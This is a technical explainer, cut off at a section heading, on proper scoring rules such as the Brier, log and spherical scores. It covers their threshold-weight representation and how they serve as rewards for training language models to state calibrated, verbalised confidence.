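# How proper scoring rules shape the confidence that trained language models state

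## What is a proper scoring rule, and what does it ask of a model that states its confidence?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier sought a grade that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Under such a rule, which statisticians call proper, a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely expects the best grade from saying 70%. Economists now use proper rules to find out what people believe, and the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus grade their entrants with the two best-known proper rules. More recently, researchers have used the same formulas as rewards for training language models to say how sure they are.

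A language model asked which country drinks the most tea per person may write "Turkey" and, if the prompt calls for it, "Confidence: 80%". The percentage is a verbalised confidence, a probability that the model writes out as text. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to attach such numbers to its answers in arithmetic. They contrasted these numbers with the probabilities that a model assigns internally to tokens, the fragments of words from which it builds its text. Token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. "Turkey", "It's Turkey" and "The answer is Turkey" make the same claim and split its probability between them, so each can have a low probability even when the claim is nearly certain. The written percentage is about the claim itself, and any system that produces text can supply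 one.

### Too high and too extreme

The 80% after "Turkey" is an answer confidence, the stated probability that the model's own answer is correct. An event forecast is the stated probability that an event in the outside world will happen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the official report for March 2026 would show that US consumer prices had risen at least 4.0% over the year. Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also grades models on event forecasts, using the Brier score.

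The same scoring arithmetic applies to a model's confidence in its own answer and to its forecast of an event, but "overconfident" means something different in each case. A model is overconfident in its answers if its stated confidence exceeds its actual success rate, as when it writes 80% and is right 60% of the time. It is underconfident if its stated confidence is below that rate. With an event, someone else wrote the question and could have asked the opposite. A 3% forecast that inflation will reach 4.0% is the same as a 97% forecast that it will not, so a high number does not in itself show more confidence than a low one. An overconfident forecast is therefore one too close to 0 or 1, and Turtel and colleagues use "low-tail overconfidence" for forecasts too near zero. A hedged forecast is closer to 50% than the model's information warrants.

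When both the stated number and the actual frequency lie above one half, the two usages agree. Below one half they reverse:

| Actual frequency | Stated | Read as answer confidence | Read as event forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | overconfident | overconfident |
| 80% | 65% | underconfident | hedging |
| 30% | 45% | overconfident | hedging |
| 30% | 10% | underconfident | overconfident |

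Only 27% of the training questions in the study by Turtel and colleagues resolved to "yes", so many of the right forecasts are below 50%. A reader who applies the answer sense of "overconfident" to these forecasts will get the direction of the error backwards.

### Why the truth scores best

Here q is the stated probability, p is the true one, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right or the event happened and 0 if not. A scoring rule assigns a number S(q, y) to each pair of q and y. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), whose *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* is the standard reference, treat the score as a reward to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel report that most newer work treats it as a loss to minimise. The two conventions are equivalent, so a lower Brier loss means the same as a higher Brier reward.

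The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a better expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Brier's own score is the squared error, (q − y)², as a loss. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.7. With probability 0.7 it pays (1 − q)², and with probability 0.3 it pays q². The expected loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

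The 0.21 is the same whatever confidence the model states. The squared term is zero only at q = 0.7, as strict properness requires. For a general p, the same algebra gives (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the regret, meaning the expected score lost by stating q when the truth is p, is the squared distance between q and p.

Written as a loss, the log score is −ln q when y = 1 and −ln(1 − q) when y = 0. Its expected value has slope −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Unlike the Brier loss, it has no upper bound, so a model that states 100% and is wrong receives an infinite loss.

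The spherical score is a reward equal to the probability given to the actual outcome, q or 1 − q, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The division scales the pair (q, 1 − q) to a vector of length one, and the expected reward is the dot product of that vector with (p, 1 − p). Because the vector's length is fixed, the dot product is greatest when the two point in the same direction, which again means q = p.

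The table shows the expected scores for various confidence reports from a model with a true success rate of 0.7. The last column uses a flawed linear rule.

| Stated confidence | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.10 |
| 70% | **0.210** | **0.611** | **0.762** | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.729 | 0.26 |
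| 100% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.700 | **0.30** |

Once the model has written "Turkey", the answer is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper on training models to state calibrated confidence, that the objective probability is then 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. It is therefore useful to read p, the "true probability" of a correct answer, as the success rate across all the cases that the model cannot tell apart. Under a proper rule, the model gets its best expected score by stating that rate, and the rule can't elicit finer distinctions than the model is able to make.

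Two strictly proper scoring rules can also rank a pair of forecasters differently when neither forecaster states the true probabilities. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare solar flare forecasts from four agencies and research groups. The Korean Space Weather Agency has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. Trinity has the better log score, 0.587 against infinity, because the Korean agency at least once gave probability zero to an outcome that then occurred. The two rules differ in how much weight they give to decisions taken at different probability thresholds, and the log score gives very heavy weight to those near 0 and 1.

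### A linear score, and a mistake about it

Fang, Zhao and colleagues test a rule that rewards a model in proportion to its confidence when it is right and penalizes it in the same proportion when it is wrong. In their method, *REHEARSE*, a model plays 50 rounds of a multiple-choice game, gets a score for each stated confidence, and then answers new questions with the record of the game in its prompt. For questions with k options, their symmetric linear rule gives c − 1/k for a right answer with confidence c, and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one. They claim that it "keeps strict properness".

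It does not. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score is

p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k).

This is a straight line in c, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range. The line slopes upward when p is above one half, making the highest allowed report the best one, and downward when p is below one half, making the lowest the best. The game has four options and accepts confidences from 25% to 99%, so a model that is right 55% of the time maximizes its expected score by claiming 99%, and one that is right 45% of the time does so by claiming 25%. Neither model does best by reporting its true rate, so the rule is not even weakly proper. Scoring by the absolute distance between q and y fails for the same reason. Squaring that distance, as Brier did, turns the line into a curve with its lowest point at p.

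The other rule in the comparison is proper. It is the log score, rescaled and with a constant added for each outcome, and neither change affects which stated confidence gives the best expected score. The payoffs shown to the model are +55 points for a right answer and −87 for a wrong one at 90% confidence, and +60 and −187 at 99%.

Fang and colleagues found that the two rules differed on average by only 0.011 in calibration error and 0.007 in Brier score, which is within the spread across repeated runs. They conclude that other teams can pick whichever proper rule is easier to set up, but that doesn't follow, because one of the two rules is improper. I suspect the difference was small because REHEARSE doesn't change the model's weights, so no optimiser was pushing the stated confidence toward the values that earn the most points. Reinforcement learning does push it toward those values, which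 are 25% and 99% under the linear rule.

A correctness-only reward ignores confidence, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) include this scheme in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states, so the model gains nothing by lowering a habitual 95% to an accurate 60%. A lucky guess also earns as much as an answer the model knows.

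### Calibration and resolution

A good score can come from two separate qualities, calibration and resolution. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Resolution is how far the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

A model that is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, is right 60% of the time overall. If it states 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show a reader which answers to check. Its Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead states 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its loss is now the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 0.15. The loss has fallen by 0.09, and this reduction is called resolution.

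A constant forecast familiar to meteorologists predicts Seattle's temperature on 4 July by repeating the historical record for that date. Gneiting and Raftery call such a forecast "calibrated by construction", but it often covers too wide a range of temperatures to be of much use.

In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, the average score equals miscalibration, minus resolution (which they call discrimination), plus the unpredictability of the outcomes, which no forecaster can influence. The solar-flare forecasts show that two forecasters can have similar miscalibration but very different resolution. The Korean agency's miscalibration was 0.007 on the Brier scale, close to the 0.006 of the best forecaster, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), but its resolution was less than half of NOAA's, 0.035 against 0.073.

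### How researchers measure the errors

Most papers on language models report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the stated probabilities into bins, usually ten of equal width, and finds the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, and a perfect score is zero. The result depends on the bin boundaries, which are fairly arbitrary.

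A more serious limit for studying hedging and overclaiming is that ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2, and so does one that states 70% and is right 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore also report a signed calibration bias, accuracy minus average confidence, which is −0.2 for the first model, indicating overconfidence, and +0.2 for the second.

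Signed bias also misses some errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This makes it nearly useless for event forecasts. Suppose a model assigns 5% to events that happen 15% of the time, and equally often assigns 95% to events that happen 85% of the time. All its forecasts are too extreme, but its signed bias is zero.

A reliability diagram avoids both problems by plotting observed frequency against stated probability across the whole scale, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. For answer confidence, points below the diagonal are overconfident. For event forecasts, the slope shows the type of error. A curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, comes from forecasts that are too extreme, while a steeper curve comes from hedging.

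None of these measures captures resolution, and a low ECE on its own can be misleading. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecaster who wrote 28.5% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier loss of about 0.204. Before any training on a scoring rule, GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model they started from, had an ECE of 0.110 and a Brier loss of 0.186. The model was much worse calibrated than the constant forecaster, but its lower Brier loss makes it the better forecaster.

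The usual measure of the missing quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For events, it compares those that happened with those that did not. The constant forecaster gets 0.5, perfect separation gets 1, and untrained GPT-OSS-120B got 0.72. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so halving all of them would change a model's calibration but not its AUROC.

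## How is a proper scoring rule built from decisions at different thresholds?

People usually want a probability to help them make a decision. An editor who reads "Turkey, 80%" can print the answer or send it to a fact-checker, depending on whether 80% meets her cut-off. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is, up to a constant, a weighted sum over decisions like hers, each with its own cut-off. The rules differ in how much weight they give each cut-off.

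### One decision

Suppose the editor prints an answer if its stated probability q is at least some threshold t, and otherwise sends it to be checked. Printing a wrong answer is a false alarm, with a loss of t. Checking a right answer is a miss, with a loss of 1 − t. If t = 0.8, these losses are 0.8 and 0.2, so a printed error is four times as bad for her as a needless check.

The two costs can be scaled to add up to one because only their ratio affects the decision. Someone whose false alarms cost A and whose misses cost B should act when the probability is at least A/(A + B). If we call this threshold t, dividing both costs by A + B turns them into t and 1 − t.

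If the answer is right with probability p, the editor's average loss is (1 − p)t if she prints it and p(1 − t) if she checks it. Printing has the lower average loss when p is above t, and checking does when p is below t. To choose correctly, she therefore only needs the stated probability to be on the same side of t as p.

Her loss can also serve as a score for the model. Take p = 0.7 and t = 0.8. If the model states less than 80%, she checks, and her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If it states 80% or more, she prints, and her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. No stated confidence gives a lower expected loss than the true 70%, so the score is proper. Stating 10% gives the same expected loss as stating 70%, so the score is not strictly proper.

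The regret from overclaiming here is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, which is the distance between p and t. Reid and Williamson (2009) show in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* that the regret at any single threshold is |p − t| if t lies between the true probability and the stated one, and zero otherwise.

At t = 0.5 the two mistakes carry the same penalty, and doubling it gives a count of errors. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) compares this count with the absolute distance |y − q|, which is improper. Both have the same lowest expected loss, the smaller of p and 1 − p, but the error count is proper because every stated probability on the correct side of one half achieves that minimum, including the true probability p.

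### Many decisions at once

People may apply different thresholds to the same stated confidence. If a model states 70% to ten editors with thresholds of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, the seven with thresholds from 5% to 65% print the answer and the other three check it. If the answer is wrong, the seven who printed it lose a total of 0.05 + 0.15 + … + 0.65 = 2.45. If it is right, the three who checked it needlessly lose a total of 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. Averaged over all ten editors, the losses are 0.245 and 0.045, exactly half the Brier losses for the same statement, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09.

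The average is proper because the true probability minimises every editor's expected cost, and so minimises the sum. It is still not strict, since 66% and 74% divide the ten editors in the same way. Removing that slack takes a threshold at every point of the scale. Let w(t), the threshold weight, be how much decisions at threshold t count. The loss from stating q is then

- if the event happens: L₁(q) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t)w(t) dt
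- if it does not: L₀(q) = ∫ from 0 to q of t·w(t) dt.

The first integral adds up the misses of everyone whose threshold is above q, and the second adds up the false alarms of everyone whose threshold is at or below q.

The proof that this loss is proper takes one derivative. The expected loss is pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q). Raising q a little removes the misses at threshold q and adds false alarms there, so the slope is

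−p(1 − q)w(q) + (1 − p)q·w(q) = (q − p)w(q).

Because the weight is never negative, the expected loss never falls as q moves away from p in either direction, so no other q gives a lower expected loss than q = p.

The rule is strictly proper if w is positive almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of points with zero total length. If w were zero between 40% and 60%, a model with a true success rate of 50% would get the same expected score for stating any confidence in that range. Buja and colleagues also give the exact condition, which is slightly looser and requires only that every interval, however short, contain some weight.

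Adding up the regrets at the separate thresholds gives the regret of the whole rule:

regret = ∫ between p and q of |t − p|·w(t) dt.

Only people whose thresholds lie between the true probability p and the stated probability q choose wrongly, so only the weights at those thresholds affect the regret. Under the Brier score, which has w = 2, the regret for p = 0.7 and q = 0.9 is (q − p)² = 0.2² = 0.04. For small errors under any rule with a smooth weight, the regret is roughly ½w(p)(q − p)².

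### A test for properness

The two integrals also yield a quick check on any proposed pair of smooth losses. Differentiating them gives

−L₁′(q)/(1 − q) = L₀′(q)/q = w(q).

The rule is proper if and only if the first two expressions agree at every q and are never negative. Buja and colleagues apply this check to powers of the distance, |y − q|ʳ, and find that the two expressions agree only when r = 2.

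Powers other than 2 substantially distort the probability a model is rewarded for stating. If the true probability is 70%, the model minimises its expected loss by stating about 84% with a power of 1.5, and about 60% with a power of 3. Cubing the distance to punish big mistakes more would therefore reward the model for stating probabilities too close to 50%.

The check is also useful for designing rewards. The loss a designer chooses for one outcome determines w, and w determines the loss for the other outcome up to a constant.

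### The Brier and log weights

With w(t) = 2, the integral of 2(1 − t) from q to 1 is (1 − q)², and the integral of 2t from 0 to q is q². These are the two Brier losses. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to decisions at every threshold.

Buja and colleagues list the weight of squared error as 1, leaving out the factor of two. With a weight of 1, the integrals give half the Brier score, as in the example of the ten editors. The factor only rescales the loss, so the shape of w distinguishes one rule from another.

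With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the two integrals equal the two log losses. The factor 1 − t cancels in the first integral, leaving ∫ from q to 1 of 1/t dt = −ln q. The factor t cancels in the second, leaving ∫ from 0 to q of 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − q).

The log weight grows without limit towards both ends of the scale, and its total is infinite. The loss stays finite for any q strictly between 0 and 1 because the mistakes it counts near the ends carry small penalties. A forecaster who states 5% causes false alarms only for people with thresholds below 5%, where the penalty for a false alarm is close to zero. A forecaster who states 0% for something that then happens causes misses at every threshold, including those just above zero, where the penalty for a miss is nearly 1 and the weight has no bound. This is why the Korean solar flare forecasts had an infinite log score. Under the Brier score,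 the same mistake gives a loss of 1.

### The weight as curvature

Leonard Savage found another way to derive the weight w, which for some rules is easier than solving for it from the losses. Let B(p) be the lowest expected loss a model can achieve, which it does by stating the true p. For the Brier score, B(p) = p(1 − p).

For a fixed stated q, the expected loss pL₁(q) + (1 − p)L₀(q) is a straight line in the true probability p, running from L₀(q) at p = 0 to L₁(q) at p = 1. Under a proper rule, this line touches the curve B at p = q and never goes below it. The curve is the lower edge of all these lines, one for each q, so it is concave, bending downwards. Savage's theorem adds the converse, that any concave curve gives a proper rule. The tangent to the curve at q gives the losses for the two outcomes, L₀(q) as its height at p = 0 and L₁(q) as its height at p = 1. The regret is the height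 of this tangent above the curve at the true p.

The tangent pulls away from the curve fastest where the curve bends most. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the relation exactly, following Buja and colleagues:

w(p) = −B″(p).

For the editor with a single threshold t, the graph of B is a tent that rises with slope 1 − t until p reaches t and then falls with slope −t. Its slope changes only at the peak, where it drops by 1. Adding tents with peaks all along the scale, and giving the tent that peaks at t weight w(t), produces a smooth curve whose second derivative at t is −w(t). The Brier curve, p(1 − p), has second derivative −2 everywhere. The log curve, which is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), has second derivative −1/(p(1 − p)).

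The spherical score shows the method at work. It is a reward, so its best attainable curve bends upwards and the weight is the second derivative itself, with no minus sign. Stating the truth earns p with probability p and 1 − p with probability 1 − p, both divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The expected reward is

G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Its first derivative is (2p − 1)/G. Its second is 2/G − (2p − 1)²/G³, which equals (2G² − (2p − 1)²)/G³. The numerator is (4p² − 4p + 2) − (4p² − 4p + 1) = 1. The spherical weight is therefore

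w(t) = (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2).

The spherical score's weight is greatest at a threshold of one half, where it is about 2.83, and falls to 1 at both ends of the scale. The spherical score therefore puts more weight on decisions with thresholds near the middle, while the log score puts more weight on those near the ends.

### A family of weights

Buja and colleagues propose a family with two adjustable exponents, named after the Beta distribution in statistics:

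w(t) = t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives a constant weight, which produces the Brier score up to a factor of two. Setting both to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to −½ gives the rule implicit in boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones. As α and β increase together above 1, the weight concentrates around t = 0.5, and the suitably scaled rule approaches a plain count of errors at that threshold. The family does not include the spherical score.

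Unequal exponents move the weight to one side. A designer can focus a rule on decisions near a threshold c by raising both exponents while keeping α/(α + β) equal to c. With α = 2 and β = 6, the weight has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With α = 20 and β = 60, the mean is the same and the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

When the exponents are small, the weight may not peak near its mean. Buja and colleagues illustrate a rule for a threshold of 0.25 with α = 1 and β = 3. The weight is then (1 − t)², which has a mean of 0.25 but is greatest at t = 0 and falls steadily until t = 1.

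| Rule | w(t) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (α = β = −½) | (t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | 1,015 | 37.0 | 8 | 37.0 | 1,015 |
| Log (α = β = 0) | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| α = β = ½ | (t(1 − t))^(−1/2) | 10.1 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 | 10.1 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | (t² + (1 − t)²)^(−3/2) | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| α = β = 2 | t(1 − t) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
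| α = 1, β = 3 | (1 − t)² | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The overall scale of a rule is arbitrary, so values in the table are comparable only within a row. The log score gives a decision at a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. The boosting rule gives it 127 times the weight, and the spherical score 0.36 times.

The weights in every row but the last are symmetric about one half. Reid and Williamson prove that a proper rule treats the two outcomes alike exactly when w(t) = w(1 − t). A symmetric rule therefore gives a forecast of an event the same score whether the question's author asked if the event would happen or if it would not. Under the rule in the last row, the score would depend on the wording.

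### Where the theorem comes from

Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published a version of the integral formula for smooth rules in the journal *Psychometrika* in 1966. Savage published his account of the curve and its tangents in 1971. In 1989 Mark Schervish extended the integral to weights concentrated at single thresholds, such as putting all the weight on t = 0.5. Such integrals produce proper rules, and he also proved the converse, that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome can be written this way.

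Buja and colleagues' main addition, in 2005, was to interpret the pieces under the integral as losses from classification mistakes, with t and 1 − t as the weights on the two kinds of mistake. They also described the result geometrically. Proper losses form a cone, since adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another proper loss. The single-threshold losses are the extreme rays of that cone, and all the others are built from them. Reid and Williamson compare this, "loosely", to the way a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves.

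A recent refinement does without smoothness altogether. Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, starts from any reward T(x) for the case where the event happens, provided that it never falls as the stated probability x rises and is finite between 0 and 1. The reward for the other case must then be

F(x) = C − xT(x)/(1 − x) + ∫ from ½ to x of T(u)/(1 − u)² du,

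where C is any constant, with some extra freedom at x = 1. Jumps in T are allowed. A designer can therefore choose how to reward right answers almost at will, and the formula supplies the penalty for wrong ones that keeps the rule proper.

### A quiz with the option to abstain

The same mixture has reappeared in work on language models that draws on exam marking. When a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, a guess can only help. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the instructions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

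A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. It faces the editor's decision, with different prices.

The quiz rewards the decision to answer or abstain. To reward a stated confidence instead, a grader can ask the model for an answer with a confidence c and apply the threshold t afterwards, counting the answer as given if c is at least t and as an abstention otherwise. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopted this version in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after finding that a model trained with t in its prompt barely adjusted its refusals to the value of t.

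The grader then averages the quiz over thresholds. Let v(t) be the density of thresholds, that is, how often the grader uses each one. The result is a reward scheme, a pair of functions f(c) and g(c) that give the rewards for a right and for a wrong answer:

- f(c) = ∫ from 0 to c of v(t) dt
- g(c) = −∫ from 0 to c of v(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

The model abstains at thresholds above c, so they contribute nothing. The expected reward has slope v(c)(p − c)/(1 − c). When v is positive, this slope is positive for c below p and negative for c above p, so the best confidence to state is the true success rate. Tan and colleagues prove this for any continuous density under which f stays finite. They also prove the converse for smooth, proper reward schemes under which a model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Every such scheme is an average of this kind plus one constant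 for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the first constant is at least as large as the second.

Pruss derives the same pieces from pure mathematics. When the stated probability is above a cut-off a, the simplest rules in his proof give a score of 1 if the event happens and −a/(1 − a) if it doesn't.

### The weight depends on the payoffs

An obvious choice is to use all thresholds equally often, v(t) = 1. The integrals then give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. This differs from the Brier score, even though the Brier score has a constant weight. The hybrid's penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets −1.40, and one at 99% gets −3.62.

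The stakes explain the difference. For the editor, the two possible mistakes cost t and 1 − t, a total of 1 at every threshold. In the quiz, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) and abstaining from a right one forfeits 1 point, so the total is 1/(1 − t). Each quiz is the editor's decision with all its costs multiplied by 1/(1 − t), a factor of nearly 1 at a low threshold and 100 at t = 0.99. The conversion is

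w(t) = v(t)/(1 − t).

A uniform density in the quiz therefore gives a weight, in the editor's terms, that is 99 times as large at a threshold of 0.99 as at 0.01. To get the Brier weight of 2, the grader must use the density v(t) = 2(1 − t), which makes stricter quizzes rarer, in inverse proportion to their stakes.

| Threshold t | Quiz payoff for a wrong answer | Total stakes in the quiz | Brier weight w(t) under the editor's costs | Brier density v(t) under the quiz payoffs |
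|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 1.11 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | −99 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |

With that density, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². This score is the negative of the Brier loss, with one point added if the answer is right.

Wu and colleagues rescale the payoffs before averaging. They give 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the same as multiplying the quiz payoffs by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged, but because the multiplier varies with t, it changes how much each threshold contributes to the average. A wrong answer scores 2t less than abstaining, and abstaining scores 2(1 − t) less than a right answer. These differences are twice the editor's losses, and a uniform density now gives the Brier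 reward, 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

Their second choice is the log weight, a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)). Its total is infinite, so they cut it off at ε and 1 − ε, for a small ε. The reward is then ln(c/ε) for a right answer and ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) for a wrong one, both divided by ln((1 − ε)/ε) to keep the rewards between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.01, an answer at 90% confidence gains 0.98 if right and loses 0.50 if wrong, while one at 99% gains or loses 1. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill had already described such a rule, a "truncated logarithmic scoring system", in 1966.

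Anyone comparing weights across papers therefore has to check the payoffs first. Tan and colleagues write w(t) for the quiz density, so their Brier reward has w(t) = 2(1 − t). Wu and colleagues derive the same reward from a uniform distribution, and Buja and colleagues list its weight as 1.

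## If all strictly proper rules reward the truth, why would the weights matter?

Suppose a model can state a different number for every kind of question it can tell apart, and it is trained until no change in those numbers would improve its average score. It then states the true success rate for each kind, because under a strictly proper rule any other number scores worse on average. The threshold weight w(t) affects the model's score but not the numbers it states. Buja and colleagues make the same point about statistical models in general. Fitting a rich enough model with any strictly proper loss recovers the true probabilities.

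Yet when Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model on five strictly proper rewards, the five resulting forecasters used the probability scale differently. Leonard Savage remarked in 1971 that any grounds for preferring one rule to another must come from "departures of actual subjects from the ideal", as quoted in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011). Such departures could explain the differences between the forecasters. If something prevents a model from stating the truth on every question, the weights determine which errors reduce its reward least.

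The weights can still matter in several ways, which I illustrate with simple arithmetic. The models in the examples are invented, so the numbers are not findings about language models.

### What an error costs

The weights enter through the regret from stating q when the true probability is p:

regret = ∫ between p and q of |t − p|·w(t) dt.

If the weight barely changes between p and q, this is about ½w(p)(q − p)².

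The Brier regret is (q − p)². The log regret is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table gives the regret for three errors of four percentage points each. Each rule has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| True rate | Stated | Brier regret | Log regret | Spherical regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.0023 |
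| 95% | 99% | 0.0016 | 0.0413 | 0.0009 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.0016 | 0.0115 | 0.0010 |

The Brier score gives people with thresholds between 95% and 99% the same weight as people with thresholds between 50% and 54%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for stating 99% when the true probability is 95% is about 13 times the penalty for stating 54% when the true probability is 50%. Under the spherical score, the first penalty is less than half the second.

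The small-error formula works well in the middle of the scale, where it gives the log regret as 0.0032, but it can be inaccurate near the ends even when the error is small. For the step from 95% to 99%, it gives 0.017 instead of the true 0.041, because the log weight rises from 21 to 101 over those four points.

### Why ignorance alone is not enough

If a model can't tell its questions apart, its best answer is the same under every strictly proper rule. Suppose half its questions have a true success rate of 60% and half have a rate of 98%, but they all look the same to the model. It has to state one number for all of them, and the number with the best expected score is the average, 79%. This holds even for the log score, which penalizes errors near the top of the scale heavily.

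The best single number under every strictly proper rule is 79%, the average of the two rates. For a fixed stated number, the expected loss is a linear function of the true rate, so averaging the loss over many questions gives the same result as calculating it once from their average rate. A group of questions that the model can't separate therefore acts like a single question with that average rate.

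The slope of the expected loss, (q − p)w(q), shows why the weight has no effect. The 60% questions contribute (q − 0.60)w(q) and the 98% questions contribute (q − 0.98)w(q). The weight is the same in both terms because it depends on q, the number the model states, rather than on the true rate. It therefore cancels when the sum is set to zero, leaving q = 0.79. The same argument works for any number of question types in any proportions.

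So a model that is ignorant but otherwise unconstrained gives the same report under every strictly proper rule. The weights matter only if the model has to trade an error at one stated number against an error at another, or if it can't state the number it would otherwise choose.

### Which distinctions are worth learning

The averaging result assumes that what the model doesn't know stays fixed. If the model could learn to tell two kinds of question apart, different scoring rules would reward it for this by different amounts.

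If a model states 98.5% for a mixture of questions, half with a true rate of 98% and half with a rate of 99%, learning to separate them improves its expected Brier loss by 0.005², or 0.000025. Separating a similar mixture of 50% and 51% questions improves it by exactly the same amount. Under the log score, the first improvement is about 17 times as large as the second, and under the spherical score it is a little over a third as large. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a rule that is almost flat near 0 and 1, which gives an expert little reason to care whether a probability is 98% or 99%. Of the three familiar rules, the spherical score is closest to this shape.

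When training is limited, differences in value between distinctions can affect which ones the model learns first. These differences would not matter with unlimited training, because the model would learn every distinction it could.

Classification trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, show how the weights can matter. Buja and colleagues grew three trees on medical records of Pima Indians with and without diabetes, changing only the threshold weight. With a constant weight, the first question split the records at a blood glucose reading of 127, into groups of 62.5% and 37.5%. With a weight proportional to t¹⁵, concentrated near 1, the first question separated the 10.5% of records with glucose above 166, and 86% of those patients had diabetes. With a weight proportional to (1 − t)³⁰, concentrated near 0, it separated a group with low body mass, of whom fewer than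 2% had diabetes.

All three trees ended with eleven groups, but their splits were concentrated in different parts of the probability scale. When the trees classified patients at a 50% threshold, the two with lopsided weights were wrong on 25% and 23% of the records, compared with 22% for the tree with the constant weight.

### When the model cannot fit every question

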